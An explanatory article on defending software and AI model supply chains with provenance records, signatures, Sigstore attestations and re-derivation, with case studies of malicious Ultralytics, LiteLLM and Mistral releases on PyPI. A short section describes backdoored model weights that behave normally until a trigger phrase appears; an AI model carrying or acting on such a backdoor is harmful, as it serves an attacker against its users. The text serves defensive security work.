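# Provenance Records, Signing and Verification as Defences for AI Model Supply Chains

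## What provenance, signing and verification each establish

The supply chain of an AI model is the series of people, programs and services it passes through before someone runs it. Developers build AI systems from software packages, datasets and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and they take most of these from strangers who publish them on public sites. Registries, such as PyPI for Python, distribute software packages, and model hubs, such as Hugging Face, distribute models and datasets. An artifact is any file or set of files that moves along this chain.

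A provenance record is a statement of where an artifact came from and how it was made, and it may be false. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key, or of an identity bound to a key, approved a particular file or statement. Verification means checking a claim, which can involve confirming a signature, rebuilding an artifact to compare the results, or searching its contents for harm. An artifact can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

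### From training data to a running model

Suppose a team wants to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own server. The original is too large for the server, so the team downloads a compressed copy that a volunteer made, along with a Python library that loads and runs it.

The library began as source code. A build system turned the code into a package, the registry published the package, and the team's installer fetched it along with its dependencies. Attackers have targeted nearly every one of these steps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how a build system made an artifact, and its *Supply chain threats* lists examples. An attacker broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language, and inserted two malicious changes. At the software company SolarWinds, an attacker planted a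 program on the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build without changing the source code. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers downloaded directly. Another attacker uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a popular tool.

The model has its own supply chain. In an October 2023 blog post, Google proposed that developers treat a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency. The analogy works well for listing attacks. An attacker can poison the data, alter the training code, take over the machines that do the training, or swap the weights on the hub afterwards.

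To make the compressed copy, the volunteer ran a conversion program that rounded the weights to fewer bits and wrote them in another file format. He could have altered the weights during conversion, or an attacker could have tampered with the program without his knowledge. Loading the copy is also a risk, because some model formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Even if the lab that trained the model did everything right, the team has a file that the lab did not make. A signature on the lab's original cannot verify the copy, because the copy's bytes are different.

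### Four questions about a download

The team can ask four things about either download, and each calls for a different method.

| Question | Method | What the method leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this come from? | Provenance record | Whether the record is true |
| Is it unchanged since someone approved it? | Signature check | Whether that person deserves trust |
| Did the stated process really produce it? | Re-derivation: making it again from the stated inputs | Whether the inputs were sound |
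| Is it harmful? | Inspection: malware scanning, code review, tests of the model | Harm that the tests did not bring out |

Good answers to the first three questions do not settle the fourth. SLSA's list of cases includes SpySheriff, a malicious program that its producer sold as protection against spyware. It could have had an accurate record of its origin, an intact signature and a perfect rebuild. SLSA does not protect against malicious producers of closed-source software.

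### Digests and signatures in small numbers

A digest is a short value that a program computes from a file with a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest whether the file holds one word or a hundred gigabytes of weights. The digest of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and capitalising the H changes that to 185f8db3. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the American standards agency NIST, specifies functions for which nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. If the team knows the right digest, it can compute the digest of its download and compare the two.

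Checking a file's digest works only if the team knows the right digest. If the team takes it from the web page that offers the download, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three signature techniques, of which RSA is the easiest to work through by hand.

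Suppose a lab has the public key (33, 3) and the private exponent 7, and the digest of its model file is 5. Real digests are enormous numbers, and real RSA signatures involve padding that this example leaves out. To sign, the lab raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, the team raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, and again divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the digest of the file the team holds. Anyone who can split 33 into its prime factors can work out the private exponent. This is trivial for 33 but, as far as anyone publicly knows, infeasible for the numbers of 2,048 bits or more that NIST requires.

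Now someone changes the file on a download mirror. The team computes the digest of the file it received and gets 9. The lab's signature still yields 5, so the check fails, and the attacker cannot produce a matching signature without the private exponent. The team cannot tell from the failure alone whether the file was attacked, because a damaged download fails in the same way. NIST warns that a failed check supports no inference about whether the data is correct.

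A cleverer attacker signs the altered file himself. He makes a key pair with the public key (55, 3) and the private exponent 27, and computes the signature 4 for the digest 9. He publishes the file, the signature and his public key under a name that resembles the lab's. The team cubes 4 to get 64, divides by 55 and finds the remainder 9, which matches the digest. The check passes because the attacker did sign this file. The same signature gives 31 and fails when checked against the lab's public key, but the team discovers this only if it already knew the lab's key and insisted on using it. NIST notes that anyone with a consistent key pair can sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it.

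A full signature check confirms that the signature is valid, that it covers the files at hand, and that it comes from the expected signer. For a model of many files, the signer usually signs a manifest that lists them all with their digests. The first two checks are computations, but for the third the team must already know which signer to expect, because the download cannot supply that information.

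### Attestations

According to SLSA's *Software attestations*, a bare signature on a file might indicate who produced the file or that the file is fit for some purpose, so the signer and checker have to agree beforehand on which it means. An attestation makes the meaning explicit. It is a signed statement with a subject (the artifact, usually identified by its digest), a claim about that subject, and a signer. For the team's library, the subject would be the package file, the claim might be that a particular build workflow made it from a particular version of the source code, and the signer would be the build platform. The signature covers the statement, and the digest in the statement ties it to the file.

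SLSA's *Build* guidance sets out how to check a provenance statement. The team checks its signature and matches the subject's digest to the package. It looks up the signer in its own list of trusted build platforms. Then it checks that the statement lists the expected source repository and kind of build, and no unexpected parameters.

This last comparison is tedious to set up but provides much of the protection. An attacker who cannot write to the official repository may still be able to run builds and publish packages. He can copy the repository, add malicious code, and have an uncompromised build platform build the copy. The platform then issues a genuine attestation that correctly names the copy as the source. A team that checks only the signature will accept the package, while a team that also checks that the source is the official repository will reject it.

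The producer can supply the expected values through an authenticated channel. In the Go ecosystem, the package name is the location of the source repository, so users can read the expected repository from the name. If neither source is available, a user can accept the first version as it is and raise an alert when a later version's provenance differs, but this is reasonable only if the first version was clean.

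Even a complete check does not show that the claims in a signed statement are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. Kainan and Hershman (2026) make this point about valid signatures in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog for signed records of what coding agents do. A build attestation is about as reliable as the platform that issued it. SLSA grades platforms by build levels for this reason, but even Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the platform itself, such as by a malicious insider.

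### Signing with a login: Sigstore

Long-lived keys are a nuisance. Signers lose them or have them stolen, users struggle to find the right public key, and after a theft somebody must persuade everyone to switch to a new key without looking like an attacker. Sigstore, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, lets people sign with an identity they already have. The process runs as follows:

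1. The signer logs in to an account, for example at Google or GitHub. If an automated build workflow does the signing, it presents a token that identifies the workflow.
2. The signing program makes a fresh key pair and sends the public key, with proof of the login, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the proof and issues a short-lived certificate that binds the key to the identity.
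3. The program signs the artifact and discards the private key.
4. The program enters the artifact's digest, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

To check the result, the team's software verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, checks that the certificate contains the expected identity, traces the certificate back to Sigstore's root keys, and confirms that Rekor contains the entry. It also needs a trustworthy timestamp to confirm that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. Rekor used to supply the timestamp, but Sigstore's developers removed timestamps from the redesigned Rekor v2, so clients must now get them elsewhere.

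Several large distributors have adopted Sigstore. The project's examples include PyPI, which adopted Sigstore-signed attestations in November 2024, and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, which began signing models in July 2025.

An attacker can still open an account, sign his own file with it, and receive a certificate that correctly names the account. That account may be a throwaway, or it may belong to a victim. Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity, so a thief who controls an account can get a certificate in the victim's name. Google's 2023 argument that signatures would let users trace a tampered model that passed the check directly back to the malicious actor therefore seems too optimistic.

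### What a public log adds

Sigstore addresses stolen identities by recording signing events in Rekor, a public transparency log. The log's operator can add entries but cannot remove any without being detected. The lab can search the log for signatures in its name that it never made.

The guarantee relies on a Merkle tree. The log's operator computes a digest of every entry, joins neighbouring digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until only one digest, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a given one, the operator supplies about 20 digests, one for each level of the tree, and anyone can recompute the root from these and the entry. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an internet standard for logging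 website certificates, uses the same technique. An operator might still try to show different logs to different people. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announcement promises stronger protection through witnessing, in which outside parties confirm that the log only grows.

None of this prevents a bad signature. The original standard, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency* (2013), states that the logs do not stop an authority from issuing a wrong certificate, but let the people named in certificates find out. Someone still has to check the logs. Fulcio does not do this, and Sigstore leaves it to users to watch for certificates issued in their names.

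It is hard to tell how many people monitor the log. The Sigstore users interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) valued the log and the login-based identities, and only one mentioned the burden of monitoring the log. That might mean that monitoring is easy, or that few people try it. Searching the log has become simpler since Blauzvern and Martin-Jones (2025) released a public copy that anyone can query, as described in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*.

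### Making the artifact again

A signed record is the signer's claim about how an artifact was made. Re-derivation tests that claim by running the stated process on the stated inputs and comparing the result with the published artifact.

A build is reproducible if the same inputs always produce bit-for-bit identical output. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* reserves "verified reproducible" for a stricter practice, in which two or more independent build platforms corroborate the result. This defends against a case like SolarWinds, since a clean platform building from the clean source would have produced a different file. It cannot detect a malicious change in the source code, because every honest rebuilder will reproduce it. The rebuilders must also be independent in practice, because a flaw in pipeline software they all use can let an attacker compromise them all.

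How much this helps the team depends on which step it wants to repeat. It can rebuild the library if the build is reproducible. It can probably repeat the compression if the volunteer named the original weights, the conversion program and the settings. To repeat the training, it would need the full dataset, the code and as much computing power as the lab used, and small differences between machines could still produce different weights. For training, outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on signed records.

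### Malicious code and malicious weights

Inspection is the only one of the four methods that addresses harm directly, and for models it has two quite different targets.

The first is ordinary malicious code that travels with the model, either inside the model file or in a script beside it. It runs on the team's server when the library loads the model, and it can do anything other malware can, such as steal passwords. Google noted in 2023 that many models allow the same kind of code execution that attackers exploit in conventional software. The familiar defences are to scan the files for dangerous instructions or to refuse formats that can hold code.

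Malicious behaviour can also be in the weights themselves. In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains the model to behave normally until a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input, and then to give the answer the attacker wants. The file may contain only numbers, so a malware scanner has no malicious code to find. Converting the model to a format that holds only numbers removes packaged code, but does not ensure that a backdoor is removed.

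Testers can look for a backdoor by running the model on many inputs, but they do not know the trigger. Google judged that inspecting a model is not enough to determine whether someone has injected bad behaviour into it, compared the task to reverse engineering a program to find malware, and concluded that users need to know how the model was made. The conclusion is sound, but a record of the training data helps only once somebody knows that a certain dataset is poisoned. Until then, nothing in an accurate record distinguishes a poisoned training run from a clean one.

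### Recording and blocking

A team can collect all these records and still install the malicious file. According to SLSA's guidance, provenance does nothing until somebody examines it, and detecting a failed check has limited benefit unless a person or a program acts on it. Blocking an artifact requires a policy that specifies which records, signers and test results are good enough, and a program that enforces it. NIST likewise leaves the response to an invalid signature to each organisation's policy.

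Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a proposal for controlling what AI coding agents may release, writes that "observation is not admission". He cites the policy engines that guard server clusters, which evaluate each incoming object at a fixed boundary and then allow it, deny it, or only issue a warning. The same check on the same record can therefore protect the cluster or just add a line to a log file, depending on the engine's setting.

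A registry that checks provenance at upload protects all its users at once, but the protection fails if an attacker compromises the registry. Users who check at download are protected even then, but they have to set up the check themselves.

A verification policy needs a rule for missing records, because an attacker who cannot forge an attestation can leave it out. A policy that only checks attestations when they are present will let the package through. In Kainan and Hershman's design, a missing record fails verification just as an unverifiable one does. On public model hubs, this rule would also reject models from honest volunteers who never signed anything.

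Records that don't block an attack come too late to protect the first people who install a malicious release, but they are still useful. They can narrow an investigation. According to SLSA, provenance in the Codecov case would have shown that the malicious file had not come from the expected source by the expected route. They may also deter tampering, since Google expects signatures to discourage the owners of a model hub from swapping models. And they help to find the people affected. If researchers discover a flaw in a training framework, provenance records show which models need retraining, and a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components) shows which products contain a vulnerable package.

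The team with the volunteer's compressed model might have no record to check. It could refuse the file, download the lab's original weights, check the lab's signature if there is one, and compress the weights itself. The team would then no longer have to trust the volunteer, but it would still be trusting the conversion program and whatever the lab trained into the weights.

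## How attestations traced the Ultralytics attack of December 2024

The computer-vision company Ultralytics makes a Python library of the same name that finds and labels objects in images. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) puts the library's downloads at 61 million. In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions on PyPI. Two had valid attestations from the project's own build workflow and two had none. Investigators used this difference to work out how the attacker had published each pair.

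### From identity token to public record

A project that builds its releases automatically must give the build workflow a way to log in to PyPI. The older way is an API token, in effect a long password that the project stores on GitHub and that works until someone revokes it. Trusted Publishing uses short-lived credentials instead. The maintainer tells PyPI once which workflow in which repository may upload the project's releases, and the workflow then obtains a new credential each time it publishes.

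PyPI's attestations grew out of this arrangement. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), from the security company that built the feature with PyPI, describes the process. For a project on GitHub it goes roughly like this:

1. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token, which names the repository, the workflow file and the commit (the exact version of the source code).
2. PyPI compares the token with the publisher that the maintainer registered, and returns an upload credential that soon expires.
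3. The workflow also uses its identity to get a signing certificate from Sigstore's Fulcio, which copies the repository, workflow and commit into it.
4. The workflow signs a short statement that contains the package's file name and SHA-256 digest, and Sigstore's public log records the signature.
5. PyPI receives the package with its attestation. It checks the signature, the digest and the file name, and checks that the certificate names the registered publisher. If any of this fails, it rejects the upload.
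6. PyPI publishes the attestation. Anyone can read it on the file's web page or download it through a public interface, the Integrity API.

After the second step, PyPI can identify the workflow that is uploading, but it can't publish the identity token as evidence because the token is secret. If it published only the facts in the token, users would have to trust PyPI to report them accurately. A certificate from Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, lets users check those facts themselves. They still depend on PyPI to provide the attestation. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024), the standard that defines the attestation format, acknowledges that a dishonest registry could alter a package and omit its attestation.

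PyPI previously let maintainers upload a PGP signature with each file (PGP is an older system in which signers manage their own long-lived keys). When PyPI (2023) reviewed three years of signatures, it counted about 50,000 from 1,069 keys and could not find about 30% of the keys. It stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023. As Woodruff and colleagues explain, PyPI could not tell which key was the right one for a project, so it couldn't check the signatures it distributed. A PGP signature also usually covered only the file, not information about where it came from.

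Attestations fix both problems, and PyPI also wanted them to spare maintainers the trouble of long-lived keys. From 29 October 2024, projects that used Trusted Publishing through the standard GitHub publishing action produced attestations by default. That is probably why Ultralytics had attestations when it was attacked five weeks later. In mid-November, 5% of the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI had them, though about two-thirds of the 360 had not made a release since the feature arrived.

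### Two ways onto PyPI

The attacker got in through a workflow that formatted outsiders' contributions. The workflow had access to the project's secrets even when an outsider had proposed the change, and it inserted the name of the outsider's branch into a shell command. An account called openimbot opened two draft pull requests from branches whose names contained a command. GitHub's machine ran the command, which downloaded a script that read secrets from the machine's memory. William Woodruff, an engineer at Trail of Bits and the lead author of PEP 740, investigated the attack. According to his *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (2025), the attacker obtained a token for writing to the build cache, the access token of a bot account, and a PyPI API token that the project no longer used.

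A build cache saves time by storing downloaded dependencies between runs. GitHub did not securely separate the caches of different branches, so a run triggered by a stranger could plant an entry that the release workflow would later load, and the attacker planted one. On 4 December the bot account, presumably under the attacker's control, pushed a change that started a release. The attacker had also disabled a condition that allowed only the chief executive, Glenn Jocher, to start one. The release workflow loaded the poisoned cache, built a package containing the attacker's code, signed it and uploaded it as version 8.3.41. Version 8.3.42 followed the next day in the same way.

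The maintainers fixed the workflow and published two clean versions, but did not revoke the old API token. About 36 hours after 8.3.42 was removed, the attacker used the token to upload 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time without going through the repository or the workflow.

The times in this table come from PyPI's audit log, as reproduced in Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024). The payload information comes from Schulz and colleagues.

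| Version | Route | Attestation | Payload | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | Project's release workflow | Valid | Cryptocurrency miner | 12 hours 24 minutes |
| 8.3.42 | Project's release workflow | Valid | Cryptocurrency miner | 1 hour |
| 8.3.45 | Old API token | None | Theft of environment variables | Not confirmed |
| 8.3.46 | Old API token | None | Cryptocurrency miner | Not confirmed |

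The miner was XMRig, which uses the victim's processor to earn the cryptocurrency Monero. In the first two versions, it started when a program used the library's main function, creating a YOLO model.

Version 8.3.45 was more dangerous than the miner because it could have led to further attacks. As soon as a program imported it, it sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens. The attacker collected them through a free web service that stored only the first 100 requests per address, and the address for Linux machines filled up in 43 seconds. Of the 196 requests that Schulz and colleagues could read across the two addresses, 94 came from GitHub's build machines, the same kind of machine from which the attacker had stolen Ultralytics' own secrets. Woodruff called the attack "relatively harmless and noisy" and thought everyone had been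 lucky, which is fair for the miner but too generous for 8.3.45. Woodruff's comment that the attacker only injected a miner both times overlooks this version.

### What investigators could rule out

Users discovered the attack without using attestations. One noticed that the code in version 8.3.41 differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that the new version was using 100% of the processor. Some users of Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's machines, found that Google had banned them for suspected abuse.

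The attestations became useful once people knew something was wrong. An attacker can get a malicious package onto PyPI by stealing an upload token, putting bad code in the repository, interfering with the build, or tampering with the package on PyPI itself. For the first two malicious versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the digests in the attestations matched the malicious files, so nobody had swapped the files after the workflow signed them. The certificates named the project's registered workflow. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, concludes from these records that the two versions were not uploaded with an API token. The malicious code had to be in the source repository or enter during the build.

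The attestation identified the exact commit, which made it easy to compare the published package with its public source. The malicious code was missing from the source, which suggested that it had been added during the build. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who had published a method for poisoning GitHub's build caches seven months earlier, then identified the cache as the attacker's way in. Woodruff said that the signed timestamp and exact source reference in the attestations corroborated Khan's explanation.

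The attestations alone could not have led anyone to the cache, because they contain nothing about it. Khan's research, which Gooding quotes, had already described this limit. An attestation links a package to a build job and a commit, so a careful user can read the workflow file and decide that it looks unsafe, but can't look inside the cache that the job loaded. The records couldn't identify the attacker either, because an Ultralytics workflow had done the signing and the certificates named that workflow.

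The second pair of releases, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, had no attestations, and no activity in the repository explained them. PyPI inferred that someone had uploaded them with a token. The missing attestations were suspicious because Ultralytics had been publishing through a workflow that signed by default. They would have meant little for a project that never produced attestations, and most projects didn't at the time.

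PyPI's administrators can presumably see in their own logs how each uploader logged in, so they might have ruled out the token without any attestation. The attestations helped outsiders more, because they let Woodruff and other researchers check which workflow had published the files, and from which commit, without asking PyPI or Ultralytics. The researchers could do this within days, while the attack was still going on.

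### The claim that the attack bypassed provenance signing

Jocher's security advisory described a "sophisticated supply chain attack that bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff replied that the attack had not bypassed signing, because Ultralytics' workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. He also disagreed that the attack was sophisticated, since the attacker had used a ready-made script against a publicly known weakness, and the same Ultralytics component had contained a vulnerability of the same type earlier that year. PyPI also stated that the attacker had not used a security flaw in PyPI.

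Each side had an interest in the answer. Jocher's wording moved some of the blame from his company to PyPI, and Woodruff had helped to design the system he was defending. But outsiders could check Woodruff's account of the first two versions against the public log, which supported it.

Jocher's word fits the second pair of releases better. There the attacker avoided attestations by uploading with a token, which worked because PyPI accepts uploads without attestations by design. *PEP 740* requires PyPI to reject an attestation that fails verification, but makes no recommendation on whether uploads must have one. If a project left an old token active, anyone who obtained it could still upload releases, even if the project had adopted Trusted Publishing.

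PyPI could close this gap without help from users. Gooding (2024) reports in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* that PyPI contributors began to discuss revoking tokens automatically. They could not revoke all tokens for projects with a Trusted Publisher, because some of those projects also upload from platforms that Trusted Publishing does not support. Instead, they considered revoking a token only if the project had recently used Trusted Publishing and the token had gone unused for a set period. A rule like this could have stopped the second pair of malicious releases if the token had been idle long enough.

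In version 8.3.48, Ultralytics split its publishing workflow into separate stages for checking, building, publishing and notification. This can keep code that runs during the build away from the publishing credentials. The split alone would not have stopped the release of 8.3.41, because the build stage would still have loaded the poisoned cache and the publishing stage would have signed the resulting package.

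### Whether installers now check

In his analysis, Larson predicted that this type of attack will be less effective once tools record a package's expected provenance, because missing provenance will stand out at install time.

The forecast applies only to the second pair. If a user's installer had recorded that Ultralytics releases come from the project's own release workflow, it could have stopped when version 8.3.45 arrived without an attestation. But it would have accepted version 8.3.41, which came from exactly that workflow. Even with perfect adoption, users would have been exposed to 8.3.41, which was on PyPI for more than 12 hours.

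Adoption is also slow. Trail of Bits admitted in 2024 that installers did not verify attestations. The company was planning a plugin system for pip, Python's standard installer, and wanted installers to record which publisher each package had come from. A lockfile, which lists the exact packages a project uses and their digests, is the natural place to store that record.

Python's standard lockfile, pylock.toml, can now include the publisher of each package. In *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* on snarky.ca, Python developer Brett Cannon shows an example entry for a package called packaging, which lists GitHub, the repository pypa/packaging and the workflow publish.yml. A program could compare this entry with PyPI's current record and raise an alarm if they differ, which Cannon notes would not take much code. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that pip 26.1 had added lockfile support.

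The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, written after March 2026, states that neither pip nor uv, a popular faster installer, checks the recorded publishers before installing. The pip plugin system still had not shipped. The handbook mainly advises reviewing every lockfile update for a publisher that has changed or disappeared. A careful reviewer could catch a release like 8.3.45 this way, but a team that approves updates automatically or has no lockfile would miss it.

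Part of the delay is technical. In *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, a discussion among Python developers, a contributor who hoped to add the check to uv said the main obstacle was the lack of a stable Sigstore library in Rust, the language uv is written in. Python has a Sigstore library, but pip could not use it either.

Users who want the check today can run a separate program. ONNX, a project that maintains a common format for AI models, gives its users a command that verifies a release and confirms that it came from the onnx/onnx repository. Others have automated the check in their build pipelines. According to the description of one such script, *Verifies pypi-attestations in a build pipeline*, pip works out the list of packages again after the script has finished, so it may install a slightly different set from the one the script verified. Installing from a lockfile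 should prevent this.

The pip release that added lockfile support also added dependency cooldowns, which make the installer ignore releases younger than a chosen age. All four malicious versions were off PyPI within a week of the first upload, so a one-week cooldown would have kept users from installing any of them, including the two with valid attestations. A cooldown protects its users only because other people install new releases sooner and notice problems, as the first users of 8.3.41 did.

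## Malicious LiteLLM and Mistral releases that lacked provenance

The last two malicious Ultralytics releases had no attestations because the attacker uploaded them directly to PyPI with an old token. In 2026, attackers also uploaded malicious releases of two other AI libraries directly to PyPI, LiteLLM in March and Mistral's Python library in May. An installer that refused every package without an attestation would have blocked both, but it would almost certainly have blocked LiteLLM's genuine releases too.

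### LiteLLM, 24 March

LiteLLM is a Python library and server that lets an application call models from many companies through one interface. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that such a library holds the keys to every model provider an organisation uses, which makes it an attractive target.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon after by 1.82.8. Both contained a program that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an address resembling the project's own. In 1.82.7, the program ran when an application loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. In 1.82.8, the attacker also put it in a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, so anyone who installed the package and then ran any Python program was exposed.

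Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. On 19 March the group published a malicious release of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. The group stole credentials from machines that ran the compromised tools and used those credentials to attack further projects. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how this could expose the PyPI token. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, the token was stored there as a long-lived secret, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a known version.

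Trivy is a plausible but unproven source of the LiteLLM compromise. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, sampled runs from LiteLLM's pipeline logs for 19 to 24 March and found that all of them had installed the previous, clean version of Trivy from its Linux package repository. This is hard to reconcile with Datadog's account, which lists Linux packages among the channels that carried the malicious version. Proulx thought that if Trivy was the source, a developer or an automated job had probably fetched the malicious version from GitHub or as a Docker image. Whether or not Trivy was the source, the attacker uploaded the LiteLLM packages from outside the project's normal release pipeline.

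Estimates of how long the packages were available range from about 40 minutes to about three hours. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. In *22 posts tagged “supply-chain”*, the programmer Simon Willison reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says at least two hours, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

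PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because PyPI quarantined the packages. They also rule out LiteLLM's estimate, the shortest, because the first malware report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. By LiteLLM's estimate, the packages would have been gone before anyone reported them. LiteLLM seems to have been unsure of the timing, since its *Security Update* (2026) tells anyone who installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

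Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because automated builds often fetch the same package repeatedly. The damage was still large. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

Three days after LiteLLM, the group uploaded two malicious versions of Telnyx, a telephony library. PyPI quarantined them after 3 hours 42 minutes.

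### Mistral, 12 May

The AI company Mistral publishes a Python library, mistralai, for calling its models. Shortly after midnight UTC on 12 May, version 2.4.6 appeared on PyPI. When a program on Linux imported this version, it downloaded a second program and ran it in the background to collect credentials. Mistral (2026) traced the upload to an automated worm that had spread from TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. Mistral's investigation found an affected developer device and no impact on its infrastructure. The worm also published malicious versions of Mistral's JavaScript libraries on npm, but these did nothing because they tried to run a file that did not exist.

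VPNCentral, citing Mistral, reports that the release was uploaded to PyPI at about 00:05. According to Mistral's advisory, it was removed between 03:00 and 04:00, so it was available for roughly three to four hours. The advisory gives no download count.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. The upload bypassed the normal pipeline, which uses Trusted Publishing. The worm may have found a PyPI token on the developer's device, though Mistral has not confirmed this.

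### What earlier releases carried

The missing attestations at Ultralytics stood out because the project's releases normally had them. LiteLLM's earlier releases almost certainly had none, so comparing version 1.82.7 with the one before it would not have revealed a missing record. PyPI accepts an attestation only from a publisher that the project has registered, and it states that LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted Trusted Publishing after the attacks. LiteLLM also built its releases on CircleCI, which is not one of the four platforms PyPI lists as supporting Trusted Publishing.

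The history of mistralai is less certain. The project used Trusted Publishing, and according to Trail of Bits, the official GitHub publishing action has produced attestations by default since version 1.11.0. If Mistral used a recent version of that action, which seems likely, its previous release, 2.4.5, had an attestation. But a project can use Trusted Publishing with an older version of the action and produce no attestations, and GitLab's record isn't enough to tell whether 2.4.5 had one.

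### Three rules for an installer

An installer could accept any package, require some valid attestation, or require the same publisher as the project's previous release. Under the last rule, a project that has never had an attestation can continue without one.

| Rule | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | mistralai 2.4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | Installs | Installs |
| Require some attestation | Blocks, along with earlier releases | Blocks |
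| Require the same publisher as before | Installs, as there was no earlier publisher | Blocks if 2.4.5 had an attestation |

I doubt that requiring an attestation would have protected many LiteLLM users, although it looks like the best rule in the table. A team with this rule could not have installed LiteLLM. It would have had to choose another library or make an exception for LiteLLM, and the exception would have let in 1.82.7. The rule works well for mistralai because that package's genuine releases could probably meet it.

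The third rule, which requires the same publisher, is less disruptive than the stricter-looking second rule and catches an attack that the second misses. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's whole PyPI account could register their own repository as a new publisher and upload a package with a valid attestation. The second rule would accept that package, but the third would flag the new publisher. The third would also raise a false alarm whenever an honest project moved to a new repository.

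LiteLLM suffered another attack on 21 October 2026, which would probably have passed all three rules. By then the project had adopted Trusted Publishing. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the project also signed its Docker images and let only one account, tied to one office laptop, publish releases. That week the team had temporarily widened release rights so two engineers could deliver daily bug fixes.

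The attacker had stolen the GitHub tokens of three engineers. One belonged to an owner of the organisation, and the attacker used it to switch off the protection on a branch and change the release workflow. The attacker used the second token to approve the release and the third to delete the workflow's logs. The project's own pipeline then published version 1.107.0, which contained malware. LiteLLM's explanation, reported by Help Net Security, is that the tokens had ended up in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. PyPI recommends requiring a review from a GitHub account before each release, but the attacker gave that approval with the second stolen token.

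IT-Administrator describes the malicious packages as signed, without specifying whether they had PyPI attestations. If they did, the attestations would have named the usual publisher. The Docker image's build records, however, listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the official repository, BerriAI/litellm. A policy that compared the two would have rejected the image.

The October attacker used three compromised developer accounts to publish a malicious package. In the Mistral attack, someone uploaded version 2.4.6 without using the trusted pipeline, as had already happened at Ultralytics. Both attacks count against what Mozilla.ai claimed after the March attack, in an article promoting a rival to LiteLLM. It claimed that Trusted Publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that a compromised developer account could not publish a malicious package.

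Even when a project publishes no attestations, users can check whether other records are missing. Willison noticed that the malicious LiteLLM releases in March had no matching release on GitHub, and he suggested treating this as a warning sign. The same check would have worked for mistralai. But an attacker who also controls the project's GitHub account can easily defeat it, and TeamPCP controlled Dholakia's account by 12:49 UTC on the day of the March attack. In October the check would have failed outright. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that a v1.107.0 tag existed and that its source code was clean. A user would have had to compare the package's contents with that source to find the malware.

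### The cost of requiring attestations

When PyPI launched attestations in late 2024, Trail of Bits estimated that roughly 20,000 packages could produce them by default, according to a passage that Willison quotes. That estimate is now two years old, and fewer packages produced attestations than could. Even 20,000 was a small number for PyPI, which now gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, or about 20,000 every four weeks. Adoption has presumably grown since, partly because projects such as LiteLLM start producing attestations after an attack.

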